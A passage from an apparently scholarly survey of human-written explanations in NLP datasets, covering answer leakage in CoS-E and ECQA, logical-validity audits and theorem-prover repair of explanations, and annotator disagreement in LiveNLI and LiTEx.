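Three judges each compared the two explanations for 100 questions. They preferred ECQA's in 92.33% of the comparisons and CoS-E's in 0.33%. They considered both bad in 7.00% and both good in 0.33%.

This lopsided result leaves little doubt that ECQA is the better dataset, but the judges were using ECQA's own standards. They rated how completely each explanation refuted the wrong options, which the CoS-E workers had not been asked to do. They saw the two explanations in random order, but could easily have recognized ECQA's by its length. On minimality, they preferred ECQA's explanation in 76.00% of cases and CoS-E's in 5.33%, even though ECQA's was typically seven times as long. They may have counted irrelevant text, such as the rivers sentence, against CoS-E. A good overall impression of ECQA may also have influenced their judgments on individual criteria.

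The reported agreement between the judges is less impressive than it looks. Aggarwal and colleagues calculated the correlation between each judge's scores and the average of all three judges, and report a mean of 0.774. Since that average includes the judge's own scores, the correlation would be well above zero even if the judges had nothing in common. If the scores of any two judges have a correlation of r and all judges spread their scores equally, the reported figure will be

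ρ = √((1 + 2r) / 3).

When judges score independently, r is 0 but ρ is already 0.58. A ρ of 0.774 corresponds to an r of only about 0.40. The low r is partly unavoidable, because correlations tend to be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Aggarwal and colleagues chose not to report kappa for a similar reason.

### Background knowledge and leaked answers

Sun and colleagues used a narrower standard that does not require an explanation to refute anything. They checked whether each explanation gave background knowledge that helps answer the question, and whether it leaked the answer by stating it or merely combining it with the question. They do not count leakage as a fault for human readers, since an explanation naturally leads to the answer.

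One of the researchers sorted all 1,221 explanations in CoS-E's development set. Three others independently sorted 100 of them, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.65 for background knowledge and 0.84 for leakage. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a T5 language model that trained on all of CoS-E's training explanations and then received these explanations along with the questions.

| Adds knowledge | Leaks the answer | Example | Share | Model accuracy |
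|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" | 4.83% | 71.19% |
| Yes | Yes | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" | 6.72% | 97.56% |
| No | Yes | "discount shop retail shop" | 44.80% | 96.34% |
| No | No | "This word is most relevant" | 43.65% | 57.97% |

Of the explanations, 88.45% added no background knowledge. When an explanation leaked the answer, the model was right more than 96% of the time, whether or not the explanation also added knowledge. When an explanation neither leaked the answer nor added knowledge, the model did hardly better than one that had never seen an explanation, which answered 57.00% of all the questions correctly.

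Yao and colleagues trained T5 on the first version of CoS-E, and its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 87.8% when they added the explanations to the input. They concluded that the explanations help models even though people had rated them as poor. But according to Rajani and colleagues, 58% of the explanations in that version contain the correct answer, so the model could often find the answer there without following any reasoning.

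Knowledge without leakage might help too, but the evidence is thin. Sun and colleagues report that training with just 5% of the CoS-E explanations improved accuracy on the questions in the first row of the table by 47.22%, a relative increase from 40.68% to 59.89%. The lower figure comes from a model that received explanations in the test but had never seen any in training. The unfamiliar explanations evidently lowered its accuracy, which fell on the whole development set from 57.00% without them to 46.11% with them. Compared with 57.00%, 59.89% is a small gain, and the group contains only 59 questions.

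Sun and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers the CoS-E and ECQA explanations for 120 questions. By majority vote, 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations added background knowledge, while 83.3% and 43.3%, respectively, leaked the answer. These figures come from the paper's tables, but its abstract puts the share of ECQA explanations that add knowledge at 88%, and its introduction puts it at 93%.

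The workers did not agree very well, with a kappa of 0.43 for background knowledge, 0.30 for leakage in CoS-E and 0.26 for leakage in ECQA. If about 83% of all answers are "yes", two people will agree about 72% of the time by chance, which partly explains the low kappa for leakage in ECQA but not the one for CoS-E, where the answers were more evenly split. The researchers reached 0.84 on leakage when they sorted explanations themselves, so people can apply the distinction consistently.

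The results also depended on what the workers saw next to each explanation. Sun and colleagues repeated the survey with the same 120 questions and human explanations, but paired each explanation with one from a T5 model trained on the same dataset. The workers then found background knowledge in 62.6% of the human explanations from ECQA and 45.8% of those from CoS-E, which shrank the gap between the datasets from 56 percentage points to 17. ECQA scored higher both times, but neither survey gives a reliable estimate of how many explanations in either dataset add knowledge.

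Another of their experiments provides better evidence. For 100 questions, Sun and colleagues wrote empty explanations that only turned the question into a statement containing the answer, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants". For ECQA, they added a sentence that rejected the other options in the same way. Workers imagined explaining the answer to someone without the necessary background knowledge, and chose between the human explanation and the empty one. They chose ECQA's explanation in 73% of cases and the empty one in 9%. For CoS-E, they chose the human explanation in 3% and the empty one in 5%, and rejected both in 92%. Both datasets were compared with the same kind of empty explanation, and agreement between workers (kappa) was 0.61.

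### What the requirements cost

Aggarwal and colleagues required ECQA's writers to refute the wrong options, which makes leakage almost inevitable, because an explanation that rules out four of five options reveals the fifth even without naming it. Sun and colleagues also showed workers only the explanation and the options, and let them answer "can't say". The workers identified the correct answer from 78% of the ECQA explanations and 43% of the CoS-E ones.

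A model does not have to understand the refutations to answer correctly. Sun and colleagues found that every ECQA explanation deals with the correct option first. T5 trained with 5% of the explanations in their original order answered 93.94% of the questions correctly when given an explanation. When they shuffled the sentences in the test explanations, accuracy fell to 76.66%, so the model had partly relied on position. They recommend shuffling the sentences before training, which removes the position cue. But a model trained on all the explanations in shuffled form still scored 96.56% on shuffled test explanations, probably because it could identify the one option that the text did not reject.

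Training on such explanations can also make a model worse at the original task. After training with all the ECQA explanations in their original order, T5 answered only 31.44% of the questions correctly without an explanation, compared with 57.00% for the model trained without explanations. It had learned to look for the answer in the explanation. Yao and colleagues report that ECQA explanations raised T5's accuracy from 57.2% to 98.9%, but this gain, too, probably reflects leakage more than good reasoning. Some metrics, covered in a later section, are designed to correct for leakage.

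Refuting every wrong option is also hard to do well. In a separate check by Aggarwal and colleagues, judges gave the top score to the supporting facts for 83.33% of the questions, but to the opposing facts for only 66.67%. Some options are so far-fetched that there is little to say about them. One of the annotated examples that Aggarwal and colleagues published asks what people do early in the day. The correct answer is "eat eggs", and the writer refuted one wrong option with only "Skydive is an irrelevant answer". That is no more informative than "[answer] is the only option that is correct", which Rajani and colleagues deleted from CoS-E. The paragraph for this question also leaves out the fact about another wrong option, "believe in god", although the instructions required writers to include every fact.

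ECQA's writers supplied far more relevant knowledge than CoS-E's, but their texts are long and usually give the answer away. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the four requirements, since the firm's staff and checking team would probably have kept out the rivers sentence under *any* instructions. To separate the effect of the requirements from that of the staff and checks, researchers would have to give the same writers both sets of instructions, with the same checks.

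The improvement did not carry over well to models trained on the data. In the second survey by Sun and colleagues, workers found background knowledge in 41.7% of the explanations from the T5 model trained on ECQA, and in 37.5% of those from the model trained on CoS-E. The ECQA model imitated the pattern of rejecting options one by one, but often got the facts wrong. For instance, it said that adults use glue sticks in a classroom, when the correct answer was an office. Both models were small by current standards, and the workers saw their explanations next to human ones, which may have lowered the ratings.

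In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) added human explanations from ECQA and e-SNLI to the worked examples in a prompt and tested whether this helped a language model answer new questions. Leakage matters less here, because the explanation of a worked example does not contain the answer to a different question. Explanations often improved accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Those written by another language model were competitive with the human ones, even though ECQA's writers had followed explicit requirements and had their work checked.

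## Explanations as logical arguments: fixed forms and formal checks

ECQA's writers had to list facts for and against every option, but nobody tested whether those facts logically imply the answer. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021), Marco Valentino, Ian Pratt-Hartmann and André Freitas translated human explanations from three other datasets into formal logic and checked whether the answer followed. More than half of the explanations failed, often because the writer had left out a step that most readers would supply.

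### The audit

Annotators had different amounts of freedom in the three datasets. In e-SNLI, crowdworkers wrote a sentence of their own. In QASC, which consists of school science questions, crowdworkers explained each answer by picking two facts from a large collection. In WorldTree, experts built longer chains of facts.

Valentino and colleagues took 100 examples from each dataset and first arranged each one as a set of premises and a conclusion. From e-SNLI they used only entailment pairs, with the SNLI premise and the explanation as premises and the hypothesis as the conclusion. For multiple-choice questions, they formed the conclusion by inserting the correct answer into the question to make a statement, and took the premises from the explanation and any background in the question.

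They then translated the sentences into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "for every x, if x is a violin, then x is an instrument". Finally, an annotator decided whether the premises entail the conclusion and chose one of five categories:

- **Valid, every premise needed.** "A violin is an instrument" explains why a woman who is playing the violin is playing an instrument.
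- **Valid, with redundant premises.** The explanation may simply repeat the conclusion. One worker explained why people are "bandaging an injured head" with "People are bandaging an injured head wound".
- **Missing a plausible premise.** The argument is invalid, but a reasonable addition would make it valid.
- **Logical error.** The writer has confused "some" with "all", for example, or reversed an "if … then".
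- **No discernible argument.** The argument is invalid and has no obvious repair.

| | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12.24% | 17.65% | 31.37% |
| Valid, with redundant premises | 26.53% | 7.84% | 31.37% |
| Missing a plausible premise | 38.78% | 21.57% | 17.65% |
| Logical error | 6.12% | 17.65% | 9.80% |
| No discernible argument | 16.33% | 35.29% | 9.80% |

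Averaged over the datasets, 57.66% of the explanations were invalid, but only in WorldTree and QASC were most of them invalid. In e-SNLI, 62.74% were valid, although half of those had redundant premises.

Some failures came from the questions themselves. In one QASC item, the question is what group of animals chordates belong to, and the gold answer is "vertebrates". The explanation given is that chordates and vertebrates both have a closed circulatory system, which doesn't make one group part of the other. Vertebrates are a kind of chordate, not the reverse, so the gold answer is also false, and no valid argument from true premises could have supported it.

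The percentages are less precise than they look. Figures such as 7.84% and 31.37% cannot come from 100 explanations. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of explanations only if the totals were 51 for QASC, 51 for e-SNLI, and 49 or 98 for WorldTree, so the table may cover only about half of the sample. With 51 explanations, the 95% confidence interval for e-SNLI's share of valid arguments is roughly 49% to 76%. The two annotators also chose the same category for only 70% to 75% of the examples that both classified, before any correction for chance.

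### Completing one explanation

The e-SNLI explanation about the man leaning over a pickup truck, which slipped past the template filter, shows what such a check involves. Without the orange vest, the argument has three lines:

1. A man leans over a pickup truck. (premise)
2. If a man leans over a pickup truck, he is touching it. (explanation)
3. A man is touching a truck. (conclusion)

In simplified logical notation, with *a* for the man and *b* for the vehicle, these become:

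1. Man(a) ∧ Pickup(b) ∧ LeansOver(a, b)
2. ∀x∀y (Man(x) ∧ Pickup(y) ∧ LeansOver(x, y) → Touches(x, y))
3. ∃x∃y (Man(x) ∧ Truck(y) ∧ Touches(x, y))

The first two lines yield Touches(a, b), but they don't yield Truck(b), because in this notation "Pickup" and "Truck" are unrelated symbols. The missing premise is

∀y (Pickup(y) → Truck(y)).

Adding it makes the argument valid, and the explanation becomes "A man who leans over a pickup truck is touching it, and a pickup truck is a truck."

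A program can check this version step by step, and it would help someone who had never heard of a pickup. For everyone else, the added premise makes the explanation longer but no more convincing, because nobody doubted that premise. The second premise is the doubtful one, since a man can lean over the bed of a truck without touching it. The program's check doesn't catch this, because an argument can be valid even if its premises are false.

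A more careful writer might say that people who lean over a truck *usually* rest their hands on it. This explanation is better because it gives the reader a reason to connect leaning with touching. But it fails the test, because "usually" allows exceptions and the conclusion no longer follows.

### Fact chains and semi-structured sentences

Researchers can restrict the form of free-text explanations to make missing steps easier to see. WorldTree's explanations consist of short factual sentences, such as "A plant is a kind of organism", built around a set of shared relations. Shared words connect these facts to each other and to the question and answer.

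A chain of connected facts can still fail to prove the answer. One WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is *not* affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation is that seed type is an inherited characteristic, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. Valentino and colleagues found two gaps. The last fact doesn't rule out that the environment also affects inherited characteristics, so they read it as "affects *only* acquired characteristics". The question is also about *changes* in the environment, so the argument needs another premise, that anything affected by such a change is affected by the environment.

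They accepted the first reading as reasonable and classified the example as missing a plausible premise. A stricter annotator could have called it a logical error, since adding "only" reverses the direction of the implication. Which of the two categories an example falls into therefore depends partly on how charitable the annotator is.

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) asked for more structure in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, covers 1,840 school science questions. For each question, an annotator started from basic facts, combined two or more of them into a new sentence, and continued until the result answered the question. For instance, "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" and a rule about light hitting reflective objects together imply that a mirror reflects light. Each step had to make a single inference, and the whole tree was supposed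 to contain everything a young child would need to know. A second annotator reviewed the steps.

A reader who disagrees with such a tree can point to the exact step that fails. However, building trees is slow, at about 20 minutes per question. At that rate, explaining all of e-SNLI's training pairs would take more than 180,000 hours. Each step also only had to be something "a person would typically infer", a looser standard than logical proof, so a good tree could still fail the audit.

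Semi-structured text restricts how annotators can word their explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a reading comprehension project in which annotators had to use phrases from both the question and the passage, and could join them only with a small set of connecting expressions. This let the researchers parse the sentences into a formal representation. They collected only 273 explanations this way, for two datasets.

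Wiegreffe and Marasović would impose such a structure only where a pilot study shows that people already explain that way, as they seem to in e-SNLI. Their advice follows an argument in the paper on GLUCOSE, another dataset, that explanations should not be entirely free-form. If the pilot reveals no common structure, they would keep free text and put more effort into quality control, for example by having a second group of workers edit what the first group wrote. They also ask dataset makers to document every restriction and to note whether a valid explanation needs it.

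A badly chosen form can lead to invalid explanations. QASC required writers to explain each answer with exactly two facts, and 74.51% of the audited explanations were invalid. Valentino and colleagues suspect that many questions needed more than two facts. WorldTree, which allowed longer chains, had the fewest logical errors but the most missing premises. The questions and writers also differed between the datasets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the form. Still, a pilot study would probably have shown that two facts were too few.

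### More than one correct chain

A fixed form also doesn't determine which facts belong in an explanation. Jansen, Smith and colleagues built models whose explanations looked convincing but scored poorly against WorldTree's gold chains (*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, 2021).

One question is what will most likely happen when trees are cleared from the land, and the answer is soil erosion. The gold chain is that trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. One model's chain was that tree roots decrease erosion, clearing a forest means cutting down trees, and erosion increases with deforestation. Both chains explain the answer, but they share no facts, so the automatic evaluation rated the model's chain as neither relevant nor complete.

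To find out how many relevant facts the gold chains leave out, Jansen and colleagues hired three science teachers with 8 to 20 years of experience. Rating all of the roughly 9,000 facts for each of 4,400 questions would have required about 40 million judgements, so two language models proposed the most promising facts, about 29 per question. Two teachers rated each of these from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (core). The teachers considered 98.5% of the gold facts relevant, but they also found about 18 more relevant facts per question (80,600 in total) that were not in the gold chains, which contain six facts on average.

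The choice of standard can reverse a comparison between models. Jansen and colleagues had models rank facts by relevance and scored the rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores for lists that put the right facts near the top. Against the gold chains, a RoBERTa-based model scored 0.57 and TFR-BERT scored 0.49. When every fact the teachers rated important or core counted as right, TFR-BERT scored 0.63 and the RoBERTa-based model scored 0.61. However, TFR-BERT had been trained on the teachers' ratings, so it may have learned their preferences as well as what is relevant.

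The enlarged list was still not enough for judging whole explanations. Automatic scoring with the teachers' ratings underestimated relevance by up to 29% and completeness by up to 36%, compared with the judgments of experts who read the explanations. The teachers agreed on a rating 61% of the time (kappa = 0.46). They reported that some of them preferred minimal explanations, while others considered more facts important.

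Dalvi and colleagues faced the same problem and counted only the gold tree and its reorderings as correct. In their hardest task, where a model had to find its own facts, they removed sentences similar to the gold facts from the collection so that the model could not easily build a different valid tree. This made automatic scoring more reliable, but only because fewer good answers were available.

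### Repairing explanations with a theorem prover

The audit required specialists who could translate sentences into logic by hand. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, automated this work and also tried to repair the explanations that failed. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, pairs a language model with Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. It works in a loop:

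1. The language model translates the premise, hypothesis and explanation into logic. Isabelle reports syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, and the model corrects them.
2. The model sketches in ordinary language how the hypothesis follows, then turns the sketch into a formal proof.
3. Isabelle checks the proof. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as valid.
4. If a step fails, the model receives that step and the error message. It rewrites the explanation, usually by adding a missing fact, and the loop starts again.

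Quan and colleagues ran the loop up to ten times on 100 human explanations from each of the three datasets that Valentino had audited. With GPT-4, the share of valid explanations rose from 36% to 84% for e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% for QASC and from 2% to 37% for WorldTree. Human judges found few false statements in the repaired explanations. In QASC, 1.82% of GPT-4's repaired explanations contained one, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is not true of snakes.

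A year later, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) improved the translation and gave the model more detailed feedback. In one of its examples, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, the hypothesis is "People outside", and the explanation is only that the two are at the park. The proof stops because there is no premise that men and women are people or that a park is outside.

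| Valid explanations after repair, with DeepSeek-V3 | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair (2025 system) | 41% | 17% | 7% |
| Explanation-Refiner (2024) | 69% | 38% | 31% |
| 2025 system | 95% | 90% | 73% |

### Errors in translation

A failed proof does not show that the explanation was bad. In the 2025 experiments, 13% to 41% of the e-SNLI explanations passed before any repair, depending on the language model and the system. The explanations were the same, so the differences came from the translations and proofs. Valentino and colleagues, who translated by hand, had found 62.74% of a similarly chosen sample valid.

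A successful proof can also be misleading. If the model translates a sentence about some animals as one about *all* animals, the proof may succeed even though the premise is now false. Contradictory premises are worse, since any conclusion follows from them. The 2025 system tests for contradictions by running the prover to see if it can derive "False", and uses the language model to check whether words such as "all" and "some" match the facts.

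When Quan and colleagues switched off the check on "all" and "some", the rate of such errors that people found in the translations rose by 4 to 10 percentage points. But the share of explanations repaired rose in three of six comparisons and fell by at most 7 points in the others. This share is therefore a poor measure of whether the proofs reflect what the writer meant.

In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) measured this problem on 100 e-SNLI examples. After repeated corrections, Isabelle reported no errors in 99.7% of the translations. Only 63.3% both passed this check and were rated faithful to the original sentences by a language model acting as judge. That figure may be too high, because the judge missed 39.2% of the unfaithful translations in a comparison with human annotators.

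Corrections can also damage a good translation. Among 25 e-SNLI problems that people checked, the loop fixed four translations and broke two. In one traced failure, the model added the premise that someone is human, which was plausible but absent from the source. Additions like this are especially harmful in an audit, because they supply a step the writer left out and make an incomplete explanation look complete.

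Which premise is missing also depends on the logic used to write the argument. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compared four logics on 103 problems, 47 of them about bioethics. In one problem, a patient confused by fever refuses a life-saving treatment, and the hypothesis is that you ought to give it. With first-order logic, GPT-4o added an exception to the rule about respecting refusals. With a logic that has its own symbol for obligation, it added a rule that you ought to treat the patient once the reason against treatment no longer applies. The logic with the obligation symbol had the highest overall success rate, 77.67%, but first-order logic did best on everyday reasoning. The study did not test which added premises people find more natural.

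*Prove What You Can* (2026) treats failed proofs more cautiously. Its system translates and checks each reasoning step separately. If it cannot translate or prove a step, it leaves that step out and does not count it against the model. This avoids blaming the explanation for the translator's mistakes, although an unproved step may still be wrong.

### What the listener already knows

Valentino and colleagues attribute the missing premises to people's habit of taking shared knowledge for granted. This habit is reasonable in ordinary conversation, where a friend who asks why the man is touching a truck would be puzzled to hear that a pickup is a truck. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a description of explanation as someone explaining something *to someone*, whereas a proof's validity does not depend on who reads it. Jansen and colleagues cite psychological research according to which all explanations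 are incomplete and people prefer simple ones that leave few gaps in the causal story.

On this view, an explanation with a missing but plausible premise may be good. Counting such explanations as acceptable raises the pass rate from 38.77% to 77.55% for WorldTree, from 25.49% to 47.06% for QASC and from 62.74% to 80.39% for e-SNLI. The objection accounts for much of the bad result, but not for the logical errors or the explanations with no discernible argument, which together still make up more than half of QASC.

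A standard based on the listener would also reject some explanations that pass the logical test. In e-SNLI, valid explanations with redundant premises often just repeat the hypothesis, which tells the listener nothing new. If those with redundant premises count as failures, but explanations may leave out plausible premises, only 49% of e-SNLI explanations pass.

Omissions are harmless only if the reader can fill them in, and in only one way. Most adults will supply "a pickup truck is a truck" without noticing. The omission in "A woman is a person" does more harm, because more than one label remains possible. A writer also can't know what every reader of a dataset will take for granted, and a model trained on the explanations may lack knowledge that all those readers share.

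Dalvi and colleagues deal with this by separating two tasks. A system first produces the full derivation, which others can check for correctness, and then decides which parts to show to a particular user. They built EntailmentBank for the first task and left the second to future work.

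## LiveNLI: people who agree on the label but give different reasons

Valentino and colleagues treated every explanation as an argument for its label, but people can also explain a label in other ways. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, sorts the explanations researchers have collected into mechanisms, evidence and procedures.

A mechanism shows how the label follows from the text. In one of Tan's examples, the text introduces the Puff Daddy album *No Way Out* and adds that "it" was released on July 1, 1997. The claim to check is that the album came out in 1997. The mechanism is that "it" refers to the album and the date is its release date. Evidence is what a highlight contains, here the two sentences about the album. Tan argues that evidence explains nothing by itself. A procedure is a rule that someone can apply without understanding why it works. For instance,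 one can decide whether a news sentence describes two people as married by checking whether "and his wife" appears between their names.

Annotators of the race-dog pair could likewise mention the track and the yard, point out that race tracks are not usually in yards, or state a rule that two different places make a contradiction. All three explanations support the gold label but have little in common.

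For this reason Tan considers "why does this input have this label?" too open a question, and researchers usually ask something narrower. For film reviews, one team asked annotators to highlight the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, while another asked for *all* the words that reflected the sentiment. Two careful annotators, each following a different one of these instructions, would highlight different amounts of the same review even if they agreed about everything in it.

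Tan also doubts that people can explain every task they can perform. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. People know that they should not slap a stranger, though a full explanation might require a theory of morality. People's accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable. Tan cites research on admission decisions, where people can use legitimate information to justify a preference that is based on race. An annotator's explanation is therefore only what the annotator believes, or is willing to say, about the choice.

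Tan bases this argument on psychology and did not test it on NLI, where the reasons are often simple enough to state. The argument is stronger for tasks such as predicting which posts will become popular, where people may not know the right label.

### Readers who answer different questions

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduced LiveNLI, a dataset in which annotators, unlike the e-SNLI workers, explain labels they chose themselves. The final version of the paper, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, reports 1,415 explanations for 122 items, written by 48 native English speakers. At least ten people annotated each item.

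The items come from MultiNLI, where five annotators had already labeled each one. Jiang and colleagues mostly picked items on which those annotators disagreed. In 60 items no more than two of the five had agreed on a label, in 50 three had agreed, and in 12 all five had. The amount of disagreement in LiveNLI therefore can't be used to estimate the amount in MultiNLI as a whole.

Annotators decided whether the hypothesis was most likely true, was most likely false or could be either. They could choose several labels if they explained each one. In 83% of the responses they chose only one, so most of the variation was between people who had each settled on a single label. Annotators were told to avoid the stock phrase "Just because X doesn't mean Y" and to describe the circumstances in which X does not mean Y. The explanations average 28.7 tokens, compared with 13.3 in e-SNLI.

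One premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos and argue that only air strikes would be politically palatable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Entailment received 40% of the votes, and neutral and contradiction received 30% each. If someone chose several labels, their vote was divided among them.

Some annotators thought the hypothesis was mainly about the *size* of his following. One chose entailment because "most pundits" could mean a very large following, and another chose neutral because a majority can be small, such as two pundits out of three. Other annotators accepted that he had a following and judged the *reason* for it. One chose neutral because pundits might follow him for something else, and another chose contradiction because a single event would not win anyone a large following overnight.

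The explanations show that people were judging two claims, although the votes alone suggest a disagreement about one. The two annotators who chose neutral focused on different claims. An explanation about the size of the following is neither better nor worse than one about its cause, so comparing them reveals little about the quality of either.

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* reports that readers took the hypothesis to address different questions in 28 of the 122 items. Only different guesses about what is probable and uncertainty about the meaning of words were more common sources of label variation. These counts rest on one author's judgment. Agreement with linguists' earlier analysis of the contested items was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30). The authors conclude that annotators' reasons differ from those that linguists expect, but the two analyses also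 used somewhat different lists of categories, which could have lowered the agreement.

### Same label, different reason

The paper also reports 16 cases of within-label variation, about 13% of the items, in which annotators chose the same label for very different reasons. Explanations counted as different if they concerned different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions.

In one case, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker is sick of winter and *not* summer, which assumes that both sentences are about the same season. Another also chose contradiction, but without that assumption, inferring that someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive. A third chose neutral, since the same person might also complain about the summer heat.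 If the speaker turned out to dislike both seasons, the second annotator's guess would be wrong, but the first could still argue that the premise was about winter.

Some of the variation was error. In six responses to three of the items, the explanations showed that the annotators had misread the sentences, and their labels differed from everyone else's. Six out of more than 1,400 is very few, but the true number may be higher, because an annotator who misread a sentence and then wrote something vague would have gone unnoticed. Another group later built the VariErr dataset to separate errors from legitimate differences by having annotators check each other's explanations.

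### Why the control questions failed

Crowdsourcing projects often mix in control questions with known answers and discard the work of people who get them wrong. Jiang and colleagues planned to use the 12 items with five identical labels as controls, but dropped the plan because people disagreed about these items too, often for good reasons.

In one control item, the premise is that a museum displays the original wax models of some river gods, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All five earlier annotators had chosen neutral. In LiveNLI, neutral received 73% of the votes, entailment 23% and contradiction 4%. An annotator who chose entailment argued that museums generally attract many people. Another chose both entailment and contradiction, reasoning that a museum could hardly survive without thousands of visitors, but that a big one might have attractions more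 interesting than the wax models.

A filter would have removed these annotators along with the careless ones. The explanations that show why a second label is defensible would have been lost, and the dataset would have looked more consistent than its annotators were. Filtering is a serious problem for free text because a control question tests only the label, so an inattentive worker can choose the expected label and then write nonsense.

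Five identical votes are also weaker evidence of a single right answer than they appear to be. If 73% of people would choose neutral and five of them vote independently, the chance of a unanimous vote is

0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21.

About one in five such items would thus seem undisputed, even though more than a quarter of people would choose something else.

The wording of the question may have added to the disagreement. "Most likely to be true" suits the argument about museums better than "definitely true", the phrase in SNLI's instructions. In all 12 control items, the original label was still the most popular, so the old labels were not wrong. LiveNLI suggests that hand-written control items might work better, but considers it more effective to recruit good annotators in the first place. Surge AI, which supplied the annotators, had tested their reading and writing.

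### Eight kinds of reason

*LiTEx* (2025) provides a more systematic way to count differences between reasons. It sorts NLI explanations into eight categories, six that rely on the text and two that rely on world knowledge.

| Category | What the reason relies on | Example from e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Two expressions refer to the same person or thing | "The person biking in the hypothesis is the naked man" |
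| Syntactic | The hypothesis rephrases the premise | "Springsteen is singing in a concert hall" |
| Semantic | The meanings of words | "A red plaid hat is a specific type of hat" |
| Pragmatic | What the wording implies | "Woman riding a bike means she is on a bike" |
| Absence of mention | Something is missing from the premise | "It does not say anything about there being a lake" |
| Logical conflict | Two things exclude each other | "Three is not two" |
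| Factual knowledge | Commonly known facts | "Not all houses have swimming pools" |
| Inferential knowledge | Norms, customs and likely causes | Someone in a flowery dress "need neither be old nor female" |

Highlights would miss some of these differences. In one e-SNLI item, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

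One trained annotator categorized the three explanations given for each of 1,002 e-SNLI items. In 613 items (61.2%), the explanations fell into more than one category. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral.

The annotator had split some long explanations that contained several inferences, so a single writer with two reasons could make an item count as varied. But splitting added only 102 pieces, and even if every one of them had created new variation, 51% of the items would still have had more than one category. Sorting errors cannot explain the result either. A second person sorted 201 other explanations and disagreed with the annotator on 11% of them (kappa = 0.86). Errors at that rate would spread three identical reasons over several categories in fewer than 30% of items.

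Explanations in different categories may still give the same reason. One premise mentions "a person" without giving their sex, and the explanation that this could be a man or a woman counts as absence of mention. In another item, the premise mentions two people, the hypothesis calls them males, and the explanation "Not all people are males" counts as factual knowledge. Both writers noticed the same gap but worded it differently. This helps to explain why *LiTEx* finds within-label variation in 61% of its items while LiveNLI has it in only 13%, although LiveNLI's items were more contentious. Under LiveNLI's stricter definition, many of the differences in *LiTEx* would probably count as differences in wording. The rate of within-label variation therefore depends on how different two explanations must be to count as separate reasons.

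Language models do not produce this variety unless asked to. For the Stephanopoulos item, GPT-3 explained only whether "most" implies a large following. *LiTEx* asked newer models for several explanations per item, with and without a description of the eight categories. It then plotted the human and generated explanations as points, with similar ones close together, and drew the smallest shape enclosing each group. The shape around GPT-4o's explanations contained at least one human explanation for 56.1% of the items when the model was given the categories, and for 21.6% when it wasn't.

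That gain may come more from GPT-4o covering a larger area than from it matching the human area more closely. The share of the human area that GPT-4o covered rose from 16.5% to 49.3% on average, but the share of GPT-4o's own area that overlapped with the human area stayed at about 6%. Since the overlap roughly tripled, GPT-4o's area must have roughly tripled too.

### What agreement about reasons reveals

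Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the eight categories to LiveNLI and VariErr in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*. For VariErr, the same four people labelled 500 MultiNLI items and wrote the explanations, which the paper wrongly describes as model-generated. Two people sorted 100 explanations from each dataset, and the paper reports kappas of 0.83 and 0.79. The agreement rates it lists for individual categories imply a kappa of about 0.77 for both, which is still good.

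The LiveNLI analysis focused on four annotators who had 115 items in common. When all four chose the same label, two annotators picked at random gave reasons from different categories 38% of the time, compared with 24% in VariErr. Agreement on the label made surprisingly little difference in LiveNLI. When the four annotators' choices included all three labels, pairs gave reasons from different categories 46% of the time.

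Hong and colleagues also found that a shared category predicts a shared label better than the reverse. They conclude that reasoning is the main source of variation. But part of the asymmetry is built into the categories. Explanations based on absence of mention mostly belong to neutral, and syntactic ones mostly to entailment, so the label can often be inferred from the category, whereas each label is compatible with several categories.

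The exceptions are more informative. In one item, the premise is that an author starts with some hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches were not realistic. One annotator chose neutral because there was no information about how plausible the hunches were. Another chose contradiction and wrote, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." Both had noticed that the premise did not include this information. They seem to have disagreed about what the labels mean, and a longer explanation of the text would not have settled that.

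### The same people with a text and a photo

These comparisons are between different people, whereas Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) compared explanations by the same person. They took 225 SNLI pairs with the gold label neutral and retrieved the photos that the premises originally described. Five annotators judged each hypothesis against the written premise and later against the photo, each time giving a label, an explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6. The dataset, VariNLI-VE, contains 2,250 judgments from 21 annotators.

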